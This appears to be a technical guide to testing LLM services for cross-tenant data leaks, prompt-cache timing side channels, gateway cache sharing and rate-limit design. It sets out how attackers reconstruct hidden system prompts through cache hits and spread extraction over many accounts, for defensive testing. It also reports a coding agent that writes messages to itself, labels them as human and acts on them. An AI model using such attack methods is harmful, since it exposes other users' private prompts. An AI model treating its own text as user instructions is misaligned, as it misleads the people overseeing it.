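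Requests also share a processor, and its memory can leak data after a request has finished. The security firm Trail of Bits disclosed one such flaw, LeftoverLocals, in January 2024. Some graphics processors did not clear part of their memory between programs, so one program could read data that another had left behind.

Logs can bring together users' data that other components keep separate. According to Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files*, 302.ai, a gateway to many companies' models, left a storage bucket open to the public. It held 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers and sometimes home addresses. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files. The model providers' isolation could not have prevented this, because the gateway had stored its own copy of the text.

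### The two-tenant test

The basic test needs three users. Ana and Ben belong to one tenant, and Cleo belongs to another. Cleo should never see Ana's data. The product's rules determine whether Ben should see it, so the testers have to write down the expected result for each case before they start.

The testers then plant a different canary in every store for every user. A string of 32 random hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f) is long enough. In a private register, they record which user and store each string belongs to and when they planted it. For retrieval indexes, the canary needs to sit in a document on an odd subject, such as the repainting of an invented lighthouse, so that Cleo can search for the lighthouse without typing the canary. If Cleo's prompt contained the string, the model might repeat it even if no data had leaked.

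Next, the testers try every operation on every object from the wrong account. Eight kinds of object, six operations (list, read, change, delete, share and attach) and four wrong callers (Ben and Cleo on Ana's objects, Ana on Cleo's, and someone with no valid key) make 192 combinations, though some won't exist in a given product. For each refusal, the testers should confirm that the rightful owner can perform the same operation, because otherwise a service that is down would pass every test.

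Testers most easily overlook indirect routes. A service may refuse to show Cleo another user's file but still let her name it in a batch job, add it to her own retrieval index or use it to train an adapter. The component that carries out these requests often runs with broad permissions, so it may fetch the file without checking Cleo's. A permission can also keep working after it has been removed if a cache still holds it. To check for this, testers should remove Ben's access to a shared conversation, then try to open it from his account immediately and again a few minutes later.

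Pan recommends running a small version of this test before every release that changes the retrieval settings. The test takes little work once the accounts exist. It should include a control in which the testers remove one ownership check or tenant filter from a test copy of the service and confirm that the test fails.

### Repeating it under load

Testing the 192 combinations shows whether the permission rules are correct, but it wouldn't find the faults at OpenAI and Google, which depended on timing and unusual requests. To look for faults like those, the testers send many requests at once from all three accounts. Each request contains its own random marker and asks the model to repeat it. An answer containing another request's marker proves that the service mixed up the two requests, though a missing marker may be an ordinary mistake by the model.

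While this runs, the testers disturb the system in several ways:

- They cancel requests at random moments, including after the server has sent a query to an internal store and before it reads the reply.
- They set timeouts short enough for some requests to fail and trigger retries.
- They shut down servers so that traffic moves to the backups.
- They vary the client software, the headers and whether the answer streams.
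- They shrink the connection pools so that requests reuse the same connections constantly.

Errors deserve attention even when no marker reaches the wrong user. In the Redis fault, most corrupted connections produced an error, and only some exposed data. A burst of unexplained errors after cancellations could therefore be the first sign of a leak.

The test load has to be high enough to reach the system's limits. In a separate ChatGPT outage, which leaked no data, OpenAI had moved to a new Redis cluster with a wrong setting for the maximum number of connections. The mistake went undetected in a staging environment, a limited release and a trial with production data because none of them opened enough connections to hit the maximum.

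Such tests are expensive with a real model, but testers can test much of the system without one by substituting a small program that returns the marker immediately. They can then run millions of trials of the proxies, pools and stores, without the model's own mistakes affecting the results. Batches and processor memory still need a smaller test with the real model.

### Telling a leak from invented text

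In July 2026, a user named canardleteer reported in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, that an agent had suddenly abandoned its task. The user was working on a Rust project on Linux, but the agent began looking for files in the home folder of a Mac user called "pcy" and then wrote a design document in Chinese for a PHP application. Cursor's staff replied that the model had hallucinated all of it. The user doubted this because the names were so specific, and another user reported something similar.

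In the user's records, the strange file paths first appear in commands that the model wrote, and those commands failed because the folders did not exist on the computer. So the paths did not come from a search of local files. The model could have invented them, or they could have come from its training data or another customer's session. Nobody in the thread established which.

Models do invent this kind of material. *Edward James Young's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sometimes writes a message to itself, labels it as coming from a human and then acts on it. A commenter suggests that the markers separating the user's turns from the model's had failed, which can lead a model to continue the user's side of the conversation. A customer who saw only the output could easily mistake the invented message for another user's.

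hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) shows how far an outsider can get without canaries. While stress-testing Google's Gemini API, researchers at the security company triggered an error and received what looked like another user's data-analysis notebook. Their own prompts had nothing to do with programming, and a web search found no matching text that the model might have memorised. But the notebook imported a software module that does not exist, and it carried on after steps that should have failed. A real notebook can contain such contradictions if someone edits it after running it. Google could not reproduce the fault and eventually concluded that the text might be an invention, which hCaptcha accepts as possible.

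Claims about a Claude outage on 5 June 2026 are also unproven. cside's *AI API security* (2026) relays users' reports of receiving answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic's status page recorded only "elevated errors", and cside, which sells monitoring software, says that Anthropic had not confirmed a leak. Misdelivered answers are plausible, given what happened at Google, but screenshots of odd text can't prove that they occurred.

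A canary removes most of this doubt. The chance of a model inventing a particular string of 32 random hexadecimal characters is 1 in 16³², or about 3 in 10³⁹. If the testers created the string after the model's training ended, the model can't have memorised it either, unless the company has since trained it on customer data. Testers can also count partial copies, which matter because models sometimes garble long strings. Even a fragment is strong evidence, since the chance of inventing a given run of 12 characters is about 1 in 280 trillion.

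Real customers' prompts contain no canaries, so the provider needs another way to investigate suspicious text. hCaptcha suggests searching stored prompts, or hashes of them, for the text. A hash of a whole prompt won't match if only part of the prompt leaked, so the provider would need hashes of short, overlapping passages. A long, unusual passage that matches another customer's recent prompt would be strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match is much weaker evidence against a leak if some customers have opted out of prompt storage.

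### What a clean result means

Suppose that each request has the same probability p of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 10,000 requests finds no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could therefore have up to 3,000 leaks a day and still be consistent with the test. Lowering the bound to one leak a day would take about 30 million requests without a leak, which is feasible with a stand-in for the model but rarely with the model itself. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, or 100 leaks a day, a test of 10,000 requests would find no leaks about 90% of the time.

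The formula assumes independent trials, but real faults tend to cluster. If a fault depends on how each server is set up, and the 10,000 requests reached only 50 servers, the test is closer to 50 trials than to 10,000, and the bound on the share of faulty servers is about 6%. The bound also applies only to the conditions during the test. A million requests to ChatGPT in the week before 20 March 2023 might have revealed no leak, because the change that caused the cancellations had not happened yet.

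The test may also miss leaks, because a misdirected answer in a shared production system can go to any customer. If the test accounts receive 1% of the traffic, only about 1 in 100 of their misdirected answers will reach another test account, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. The provider can avoid this by testing in a separate copy of the system where every request carries a marker, or by scanning all outgoing answers for canaries. Outside customers can do neither, so a clean result from their own accounts is only weak evidence that answers aren't being misdirected.

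### What each level of isolation stops and costs

| Separation | What it stops | What can still leak | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application check | Requests for another tenant's objects | Anything on a path where a developer forgot the check | Constant care by developers |
| Database rule | Queries without a tenant filter | Data outside the database, such as caches and logs | Careful setup, some slower queries |
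| Separate process or container | Mix-ups in a program's memory or connection pool | Data in services that all containers can reach | More memory and idle capacity |
| Dedicated hardware | Leaks through shared batches, prompt caches and leftover memory | Data in shared login systems, proxies and logs | A full copy of the model for each tenant |

A database rule, often called row-level security, stops the database from returning another tenant's rows even if the application fails to filter them out. Pan considers this stronger than a filter in the application but points out that the database can have bugs too, such as CVE-2024-10976 in PostgreSQL. The rule also protects only data that comes from the database, so it would not have prevented the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, which exposed data from a cache in front of the database.

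Giving each tenant a separate process is affordable for tools and searches but much less so for the model. Suppose 100 tenants each use 5% of what one copy of a model can handle. Together they need five copies, or perhaps eight to absorb busy periods. If each has its own copy, they need 100, more than 12 times as much hardware. For most services, it makes more sense to share the model, protect stored data with both application checks and database rules, and run each tenant's code in its own containers. Dedicated hardware suits customers whose data justifies the price, and they should ask which proxies, logs and login systems they would still share.

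Some processors also offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It can produce a signed proof of which code it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that the protection has to extend to the accelerator, the separate chip that runs the model, because data moves between the processor and the accelerator, and the accelerator's debugging features could expose that data. This protection keeps customers' data from the machine's operators and from other programs on the machine. But if one environment serves several customers, a bug in its code can still send one customer's answer to another.

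## Testing whether a shared prompt cache reveals other users' prompts

In the second half of 2024, seven commercial API providers each shared one prompt cache among all their customers, so anyone with an account could tell from the speed of a reply whether somebody had recently sent a particular text. The largest providers now divide their caches by customer, but some gateways send many customers' requests through a single provider account, so those customers still share a cache. The canary tests described earlier would miss this leak, so testers have to look for faster replies.

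### What a fast reply gives away

If the cache already covers the first 3,900 tokens of a 4,100-token prompt, the model only has to process the last 200, so the answer starts sooner. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured this time difference on vLLM. It grew with the length of the matching text and the size of the model, shrank on a faster graphics processor, and was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. On a busy server it vanished, because queueing and batching delays were much larger than the time saved by a cache hit.

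*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes what an attacker could learn from a fast reply when customers share a cache. An attacker who has obtained a company's confidential chatbot instructions could check whether they are in use, and one with a supposedly leaked prompt could check whether it is genuine. An attacker with a copy of a document could find out whether another customer is working on it. The attacker doesn't learn which customer sent the text, though that may be easy to guess if only a few customers share the cache.

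Services usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, which was 256 or 1,024 tokens on the routes that Sun and colleagues observed. An attacker therefore needs a long opening that exactly matches the start of the user's prompt. Coding agents' public instructions can serve as this opening because they come before the user's private request. The researchers collected 17 public sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all of them exceeded 1,024 tokens. An attacker can copy this text and start guessing where the private request begins.

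### How Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, played both victim and attacker, using their own accounts:

1. They made prompts of about 5,000 tokens out of random letters. Nobody else would have sent the same letters, so any match had to come from their own requests.
2. To produce a cache miss, the attacker's account sent a new random prompt, and they recorded the response time.
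3. To produce a cache hit, the victim's account sent a random prompt, in some tests up to 25 times in case the provider spread requests over several servers with separate caches. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same opening but a different ending.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and tested whether the two sets followed the same distribution.

Changing the victim showed who shared the cache. When the attacker and victim were the same user, a difference in response times showed only that a cache existed. When they were different users in the same organisation, it showed that the organisation's users shared a cache. When they were in different organisations, it showed that the cache was shared across organisations.

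The comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t, it takes the fraction of hits and the fraction of misses that had arrived by then, and it looks for the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)|

For two sets of n times each, the probability p of a gap of at least D arising by chance is roughly 2 exp(−nD²) when p is small. Gu and colleagues required p to be below 10⁻⁸, so with 250 times in each set, D has to be at least 0.28. For example, D would be that large if 60% of hits but only 32% of misses arrived within 400 milliseconds.

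Researchers detected prompt caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared the cache globally: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. After the researchers notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

At OpenAI, the globally shared cache served an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for search. Gu and colleagues also concluded from the timing that this model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model responded faster when a prompt had the same opening as an earlier one but a different ending. That is possible in a decoder-only model because the keys and values for each token don't depend on later tokens. In a model where they do, a different ending would change all the keys and values, and the service could not reuse them.

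Timing tests alone can miss a cache. DeepSeek had one, but *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* found no significant difference in DeepSeek's response times.

### A test on accounts the tester owns

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by also reading the cached-token count that many APIs return. Sun and colleagues use a four-request test, which works with the three users from the canary test. Ana and Ben belong to one tenant and Cleo to another. P and P′ are unrelated long random texts.

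1. Ana sends P.
2. Cleo sends P.
3. Ana sends P again.
4. Cleo sends P′.

Suppose the API reports 0 cached tokens for Ana's first request, 1,408 for Cleo's first request, 1,408 for Ana's repeat and 0 for Cleo's request with unrelated text. Cleo's first request read an entry that Ana had created, so the two tenants share a cache. The 0 for Cleo's unrelated text rules out an API that reports cached tokens for everything. If the counts are instead 0, 0, 1,408 and 0, Ana could reuse her entry and Cleo couldn't. If Ana's repeat also reports 0, the trial is inconclusive, because the service may never have stored the text or may have discarded it.

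For the timing test, the tester repeats this kind of trial a few hundred times and follows some rules:

- Generate a new random text for every trial. A probe stores its own text, so a second probe with the same text could match the first one.
- Make the text longer than the provider's minimum and switch caching on where necessary. Anthropic's API caches only when the request asks for it.
- Ask for a single output token, so that the total response time is close to the time to first token. Where the API doesn't allow this, stream the answer and time the first piece, an option in an earlier version of Gu and colleagues' study, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.
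- Put hits, misses and pairs of accounts in random order. Otherwise a busy half-hour could slow one group and look like an effect of the cache.
- Include trials where Ana's account sends both the original and the probe. This is the positive control, and it has to show a hit.
- Decide on the significance threshold in advance and divide it by the number of tests.

The last rule matters because these tests are run in batches. Fahey (2026) ran 18 tests in *CacheProbe*, covering three providers and six combinations of accounts and routes. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one false alarm would be likely even if nothing leaked. Dividing 0.05 by 18 gives a corrected threshold of 0.0028. One test between separate Groq accounts produced p = 0.0083, which would have looked like a leak without the correction. Fahey used a stricter threshold of 10⁻⁸, which also gives some protection against irregular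 network delays.

The following timings are invented. They assume 250 hits and 250 misses for each pair of accounts.

| First sender | Prober | Median miss | Median after first sender | D | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Ana | 480 ms | 310 ms | 0.72 | 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| Ana | Ben | 475 ms | 330 ms | 0.55 | 3 × 10⁻³³ |
| Ana | Cleo | 478 ms | 474 ms | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The control worked, Ana and Ben share a cache, and there is no sign that Cleo shares it too. Whether the sharing in the second row is a fault depends on the product. Colleagues in one firm may be happy to share a cache, but two patients using the same clinic's chatbot would not be.

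The tester should also check whether cache hits are faster or slower than misses. In Fahey's direct tests of Groq, replies took 0.77 seconds on average after a cache hit and 0.46 seconds after a miss, although the API's responses showed that it was reading from the cache. The difference was statistically significant, but hits should have been faster, so something other than the saved computation must have had the larger effect on the timing.

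### When a null result means nothing

If the gap in the first row had been 0.10 instead of 0.72, its p-value would be about 0.16 and the control would have failed. The third row would then not be evidence that Cleo can't read Ana's cache entries, because the test couldn't detect them even for Ana. A small model, a fast processor or a busy server could make the control fail. Testing at a quiet hour with the longest prompt the budget allows makes this less likely.

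A timing test can miss partial sharing even when its control succeeds. When Fahey sent requests to OpenAI through the gateway OpenRouter, 4.8% of the probes from a different OpenRouter account reported cached tokens. With so few hits, the share of requests that finish within any given time can differ between the two sets by at most about 4.8 percentage points, apart from random variation, however much time each hit saves. Reaching p = 10⁻⁸ with a gap that small would take about 8,300 pairs of requests. Fahey had 250, and the timing test found no significant difference (p = 0.61).

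The cached-token count is far more sensitive here. If the true hit rate is 4.8%, the chance that all 250 probes show zero cached tokens is about 1 in 200,000. Fahey's rule treated the counts as a positive result only if more than half of the requests were hits, so this finding does not meet it. But the prompts were random letters, and a match with another account's random letters is hard to explain except by a shared cache. For tests with random text, it makes more sense to investigate every unexpected hit than to set a minimum percentage.

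Deleting the field isn't enough to remove this signal, because customers pay less for cached tokens and can get the same information from their bills. Fahey reports a 90% discount on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. If the API returns no count but the provider itemises charges by request, the tester can compare those charges instead.

### From confirming a text to reconstructing it

An attacker who can confirm one word at a time can recover an unknown text. They start with a known opening, try possible next words, keep the one that matches and repeat. A secret of eight words, each drawn from a list of four, has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible values, but an attacker who gets feedback after every word needs at most 8 × 4 = 32 guesses.

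*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) applied this to a chatbot's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions at the start of every conversation. The attacker was on the same local network as the service, which ran on SGLang, an open-source engine that shares cached text between users. The attacker sent an ordinary message through the chatbot, which made the service cache the system prompt, then sent guesses directly to the model and timed the replies. tianpan.co's *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (2026) reports an average of 234 queries per token and an accuracy of 92.3%. The test conditions were favourable because a local network adds little noise to the timings, and the attack requires access to the model both through the chatbot and directly.

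In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked engines that share cached text in this way, in three scenarios that differ in how much the attacker knows beforehand. Their attack, PromptPeek, also uses the order in which the engine serves requests (*From Models to Services*, 2026). Some engines first serve the waiting request with the longest cached match. A later attack, OptiLeak, uses this rule, according to Promptfoo's database of attacks on AI systems. The attacker sends a batch of guesses mixed with dummy requests, and the correct guess moves ahead in the queue, so the attacker can compare the order of the replies instead of measuring small differences in speed.

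Both studies used engines that the researchers ran themselves. Sun and colleagues ran a small reconstruction attack through a commercial gateway, with a model from xAI's Grok family. The victim's account sent a known text of about 960 words followed by eight secret words, each from a list of four. The attacker's account recovered all eight in order from the cached-token counts, using 128 requests, or 16 per secret word. It needed more than one request per word on the list because every guess also enters the cache, so a match could come from an earlier guess instead of the victim's text. When the researchers repeated the attack without the victim's request, no word stood out.

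The result proves that the attack can work on a live service, but it falls far short of reading strangers' prompts. The attacker already knew the list of four words, and the gateway reported matches to the exact token. Sun and colleagues found no stable commercial setting where they could recover arbitrary text.

Many services report cached tokens in blocks, often of 128, which hides most single-word matches. An attacker can get around this if they know what follows the secret. For example, if the known opening ends 28 tokens before the next block boundary and the secret is one token long, an attacker who knows the 27 tokens after it can detect a correct guess, because those 28 tokens complete the block. Forms and templates often have such predictable text after a name or an account number.

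### What a rate limit adds

At 234 queries per token, recovering a 200-token system prompt takes 46,800 queries. That would take 13 hours under a limit of 60 requests a minute, and more than 32 days under a limit of one a minute. A rate limit is even more useful when the attacker has to guess from a large dictionary. Sun and colleagues calculate that their method would need 98,370 requests to recover eight words from a list of 2,048, which would take about 27 hours at 60 requests a minute.

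The victim's entry also has to stay in the cache for that long. If it expires after five minutes, an attacker limited to 60 requests a minute can send 300 in that time, enough to recover one token at the rate in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. But expiry offers little protection to a popular chatbot's system prompt, because each new conversation puts it back in the cache. In the paper's attack, the attacker could also put it back themselves.

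A rate limit does little to stop an attacker who already has the text and wants to know whether someone is using it, because checking takes one probe, or a few if the timing is noisy. The eight-word recovery would also have taken just over two minutes at 60 requests a minute. Sun and colleagues therefore treat rate limits as one of the conditions that determine whether an attack is practical, not as a security control.

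It also matters whether a rate limit counts requests or tokens. Sun and colleagues note that Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache toward its input token limit. Almost all of a probe is a long opening that the attacker has already cached, so probes would barely count toward that limit, and only the cap on requests would slow them.

### Gateways that put customers back into one cache

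If a gateway's customers share its provider account, the provider treats them as one organisation, so the provider's cache boundary does not separate them from each other.

Between November and December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly and through OpenRouter. The direct tests showed no sharing between accounts. Through OpenRouter's default mode, all three providers served one customer's cached text to another:

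| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Groq | Every probe that reported a count had cached tokens |
| Fireworks | Faster replies, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| OpenAI | Cached tokens in 4.8% of probes |

The sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter a key from their own provider account. Fahey reported the sharing to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after receiving access.

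Sun and colleagues still found the leak in the summer of 2026. On one OpenRouter route, text leaked between customers in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own account and in none of the five that used the customers' own keys. They also tried to test all 28 eligible models in a weekly ranking of the most used models on OpenRouter. Twelve had at least one route where customers could read each other's cache entries. Those twelve carried 33.7% of the eligible traffic, though not all of that traffic was necessarily exposed, since each model may have several routes. Of the other models, one showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave no clear result and four went untested.

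Gateways that companies run themselves have the same problem. Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways, none of which uses the customer's identity to choose a provider account. When two customers shared an account, all five leaked cache matches for both OpenAI and Anthropic models. Adding provider accounts doesn't necessarily help, because three of the gateways choose an account separately for each request, which spreads each customer's text over more caches.

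A large gateway can't easily give every customer a separate cache at the provider. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so if a gateway serves more than 100 customers from one organisation, some of them must share a workspace, and therefore a cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create additional organisations themselves.

In a small test by Sun and colleagues, a gateway computed a different OpenAI cache key for each customer, and matches between customers fell from three in three trials to none in three. But OpenAI documents the key as a way to group requests, not as access control. Fahey explains that it influences which server handles a request, so two customers with different keys could still end up on the same server. The gateway also has to compute the key from the customer's login and a secret value, because if customers can choose their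 own keys, an attacker can copy the victim's.

A test of a gateway therefore has to cover every path a request can take. In one gateway, the code that forwarded requests to Grok models kept customers separate, but the code for OpenAI-style requests did not. Sun and colleagues also chained two gateways and found that the inner one could replace the customer's identity and undo the outer one's separation. Retries and backup routes should be tested separately, because a request that fails on a well-separated route may succeed on a shared one.

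### Where the main services draw the boundary

The table gives the boundaries that Pennas and colleagues and Sun and colleagues describe, together with the results of Fahey's direct tests.

| Service | Who can share a cache |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation |
| Anthropic's own API | Users in one workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | Users in one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users in one account or organisation |
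| Google Vertex AI | Users in one project; for Claude models, one organisation |
| Groq and Fireworks | No sharing between separate accounts in Fahey's tests |
| vLLM, run by the customer | Everyone, unless the operator sets a cache salt |

vLLM is the entry most likely to catch a company out. Its developers added the salt in version 0.9, according to *Governing the KV Cache*, and Pennas and colleagues link the change to a publicly registered vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570. The salt remains optional, so an operator who upgrades without setting it is no better protected.

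Documented boundaries still need testing. One unnamed provider that Sun and colleagues tested directly appeared to share cached text between two teams that used the same conversation identifier. The researchers didn't vary the identifier, so they report only an association between using the same identifier and the apparent sharing.

### What the remedies cost

Separate caches for each user or tenant are the most reliable remedy, and a cache salt is one way to create them. However, a salt only separates users who have different salts. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) stresses that salting only isolates one account from another, so people who share an account can still probe the cache for each other's prompts.

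The savings lost by giving each user a separate cache depend on how much text users have in common. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, isolation by user made little difference when users repeated only their own prompts, but it eliminated cache hits when they repeated only each other's prompts. Sun and colleagues simulated coding agents, where thousands of tokens of public instructions precede a short private request. Full separation raised the modelled token cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times that of a shared cache, because each customer had to pay for processing the same instructions.

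The operator can avoid most of that cost by sharing only a fixed public opening that it has checked itself, and introducing the customer's salt before the first private token. In the same simulation, this cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything and exposed no private tokens. It depends on the operator classifying text correctly. Anything that varies between customers, such as search results or a user's name, has to count as private.

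Pennas and colleagues' system, which other papers cite as PrefixWall, decides what users can share based on how they reuse cache entries. It records who created each entry and flags the entry when a second user reuses it. After that, other users can't reuse the creator's text past the flagged entry. If many customers share the opening "You are a support assistant. Customer name:", it stays fast for everyone, but an attacker who tries different names gets no matches. Average time to first token stayed within 5% to 10% of that with full sharing and was up to 30% lower than with isolation by user.

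The system can't protect a secret in the first block of a prompt. It also can't stop a correct first guess, because it flags a cache entry only after someone else has reused it. In the researchers' simulations on four sets of real prompts, it protected about 96% of the prompts from an attacker who has to guess a secret. An attacker who has the exact text and only wants to confirm that it is in use needs a single try, which the system will often allow unless another customer has already reused the prompt's opening.

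Other designs, such as SafeKV and *CachePrune* (2026), check text for sensitive content and share only what looks harmless. Pennas and colleagues found that SafeKV missed about 3% of prompts, including one that identified its author as working in the only bakery in the city. They had to rebuild SafeKV because its code was not public, so their comparison may underrate it, especially on speed.

A provider can keep the cache shared and delay replies to try to hide cache hits. If it holds every reply until a miss would have finished, it still saves computing time, but customers lose the faster answers. *Mirage* (2026) proposes disguising the timing only after detecting a pattern of many guesses that branch from one opening. This limits the delay for honest users, but a single probe of a known text doesn't create that pattern, so it wouldn't trigger the defence.

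Attackers may also be able to detect cache hits without measuring time. *Where the Savings Go* describes an attack that counts the engine's processing steps, so queueing delays don't disturb it. The attack mainly requires that no other tenant's request arrive in the short window around the probe. It is also a problem for Pennas and colleagues' system, which can switch off its protection when the server is so busy that hits and misses take equally long. A busy server makes a quiet window less likely, but an operator with sensitive data would do better to leave the protection on.

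| Remedy | What can still leak | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate cache or salt per tenant | Prompts of users within the tenant | Little where customers share no text; 2.29 to 3.14 times the token cost for coding agents |
| Shared public opening, private remainder | Private text wrongly marked as public | 1.7% to 2.5% higher token cost |
| Isolation after suspicious reuse | Secrets in the first block, and correct first guesses | 5% to 10% longer to first token than full sharing |
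| Sorting by content | Sensitive text that the filter misses | Extra processing to classify prompts |
| Delay on every reply | Order of replies, or the engine's processing steps | The faster answers that caching gives customers |
| Delay after detecting probes | Probes before detection | Slower replies for suspicious traffic |

For a service with many unrelated customers, the best compromise seems to be to share the cache for the public opening of the prompt and use a separate salt for each customer after that. If the API reports cached tokens in blocks of 128 and the public opening ends partway through a block, the private tokens in that block can still affect the count. Ending the shared part at the previous block boundary avoids this, but up to 127 public tokens must then be processed again for each customer.

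## Choosing what to limit, for whom and how tightly

A limit of "60 a minute" means little until the designer decides what to count and whose usage to add together. Depending on those choices, the same number can delay an attack by months or by an afternoon.

### The unit

A cap on requests ignores how long the answers are. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the company's flagship model, one request can produce up to 128,000 output tokens, at $50 per million. All three customers below keep within a cap of 60 requests a minute:

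| Length of each answer | Output tokens a minute | Price a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 6,000 | $0.30 |
| 2,000 tokens | 120,000 | $6 |
| 128,000 tokens | 7,680,000 | $384 |

Customers can also put several questions into one request. OpenAI recommends this to those who have reached their request limit but not their token limit.

A cap on tokens alone, by contrast, allows too many short queries. A query in the 2024 parameter attack needs only about nine tokens on gpt-3.5-turbo, including overhead. A cap of 1,000,000 tokens a minute therefore allows about 111,000 such queries a minute, and the 12.8 million queries in the earlier example would take less than two hours. Adding a cap of 5,000 requests a minute extends that to almost two days, so most services need both caps.

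| Unit | What it limits well | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | Attacks made of many short queries | Long answers, several questions in one request |
| Input tokens | Long documents | Short prompts with long answers |
| Output tokens | Collecting answers to train a copy | Attacks that need one token per answer |
| Concurrent requests | Load on the processors | Slow, patient extraction |
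| Money | Expensive use of any kind | Leaks that cost little |
| Uses of a sensitive feature | Attacks that depend on the feature | Everything else |

A cap on concurrent requests limits the number of tokens generated per minute, whether the answers are long or short. If the model writes 50 tokens a second for each request, ten concurrent requests produce at most 30,000 tokens a minute. DataRobot's *Rate Limiting vs. Quota Reservations*, a guide from a company that sells AI infrastructure, combines this cap with limits on requests per minute, tokens per hour and input length.

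A spending limit is convenient because one number covers cheap and expensive models. Google limits Gemini API customers to spending $10 in any ten minutes on the lowest paid tier and $200 on the two tiers above it. But the price of an answer is a poor measure of how much it reveals. Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada cost $4, so a $10 limit would have allowed the whole attack.

A designer can derive the cap on a sensitive feature from the attack it is meant to stop. Carlini and colleagues suggest capping logit-bias requests per prompt at h̃/5, where h̃ is a number the provider picks. Each response reveals at most five logits, so the attacker gets at most h̃ logits per prompt, which is too few for the attack to work if the model's real hidden size is larger than h̃. With h̃ = 1,000, the cap is 200 requests. The provider can't use the real hidden size as h̃, because anyone who found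 the cap could then calculate the hidden size.

Whatever unit a limit uses, the designer has to check which routes it covers. Anthropic gives batch jobs, which return their answers later, a separate allowance, and an organisation on its lowest standard tier can have 200,000 batch requests waiting at once. Batch jobs suit someone copying a model, who rarely needs the answers immediately, and OpenAI charges half price for them. Separate limits for each model also increase the total a customer can collect. Anthropic counts Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 together but gives Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 their own limits, so a customer who uses all three groups has three times the token allowance.

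### The identity

The costs and harms below are judgements from general security practice, not measured prices.

| Limit attaches to | What another one costs an attacker | Whom it harms by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key | Nothing, if customers can create keys freely | Programs that share a key |
| User of an application | Often just an email address | Colleagues who share a login |
| Organisation | A new registration, perhaps with a phone number and a payment | Everyone in a large organisation when one program runs wild |
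| Payment method | Another card, possibly virtual or stolen | Separate teams whose employer pays with one card |
| Network address | Little, because proxy services rent out addresses | Offices, universities and mobile networks with many users behind one address |
| Verified person or firm | Forged or borrowed documents, or a paid stand-in | People without accepted documents or with a reason to stay anonymous |

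The three large providers set rate limits for organisations or projects rather than for individual API keys. OpenAI uses both levels, Google limits projects, and Anthropic limits organisations. Anthropic's organisation limit applies even if the limits a customer sets for its workspaces add up to more.

Limits on the same model can apply to a different identity when another company sells it. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* explains that the starting limits for Claude Platform on AWS apply to each workspace, so a tester should check whether adding a second workspace provides a second allowance. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that Google's monthly spending cap covers the entire billing account, so a second project might allow more requests per minute but not more spending.

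Network addresses are a poor substitute for accounts in rate limiting. OWASP suggests using them, or a device fingerprint (technical details that together distinguish one device from another), when a service has no reliable identity for its users. With a cap of 60 requests a minute per address, 600 people sharing one office address would each get one request every ten minutes on average, while an attacker who rents 600 addresses could send 36,000 requests a minute.

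An application that calls a provider's API also needs its own limits, because the provider counts all the application's users as one customer. Without per-user limits, one user could extract data at the company's full rate limit and leave no capacity for the others. OpenAI advises developers to cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly use, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap. Google's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a setting for per-user rate limits in Firebase AI Logic, its toolkit for adding Gemini to apps.

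OWASP also recommends a total cap across all users, which an attacker can't raise by opening more accounts. A large provider would have to set this cap so high that a single attack would go unnoticed. An attack of 12.8 million queries spread over a month, for example, adds only about 300 a minute. A total cap makes more sense for a rarely used feature such as logit bias, where 300 extra requests a minute would stand out.

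An attacker can also lock everyone else out by using up a total cap. DataRobot addresses this by reserving a minimum share for chosen customers. In its load test of a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a minute, three applications with reservations each completed between 4,172 and 4,332 requests, compared with 2,828 for a user without one. That user was active for less time, so the reservations probably account for only part of the difference.

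### How long an attack takes

If an attack needs Q queries, each account can send r queries a minute and the attacker has A accounts, the attack takes

T = Q / (rA) minutes.

For the 12.8 million queries in the earlier example:

| Limit per account | Accounts | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 a minute | 1 | 148 days |
| 3,000 a minute | 1 | 3 days |
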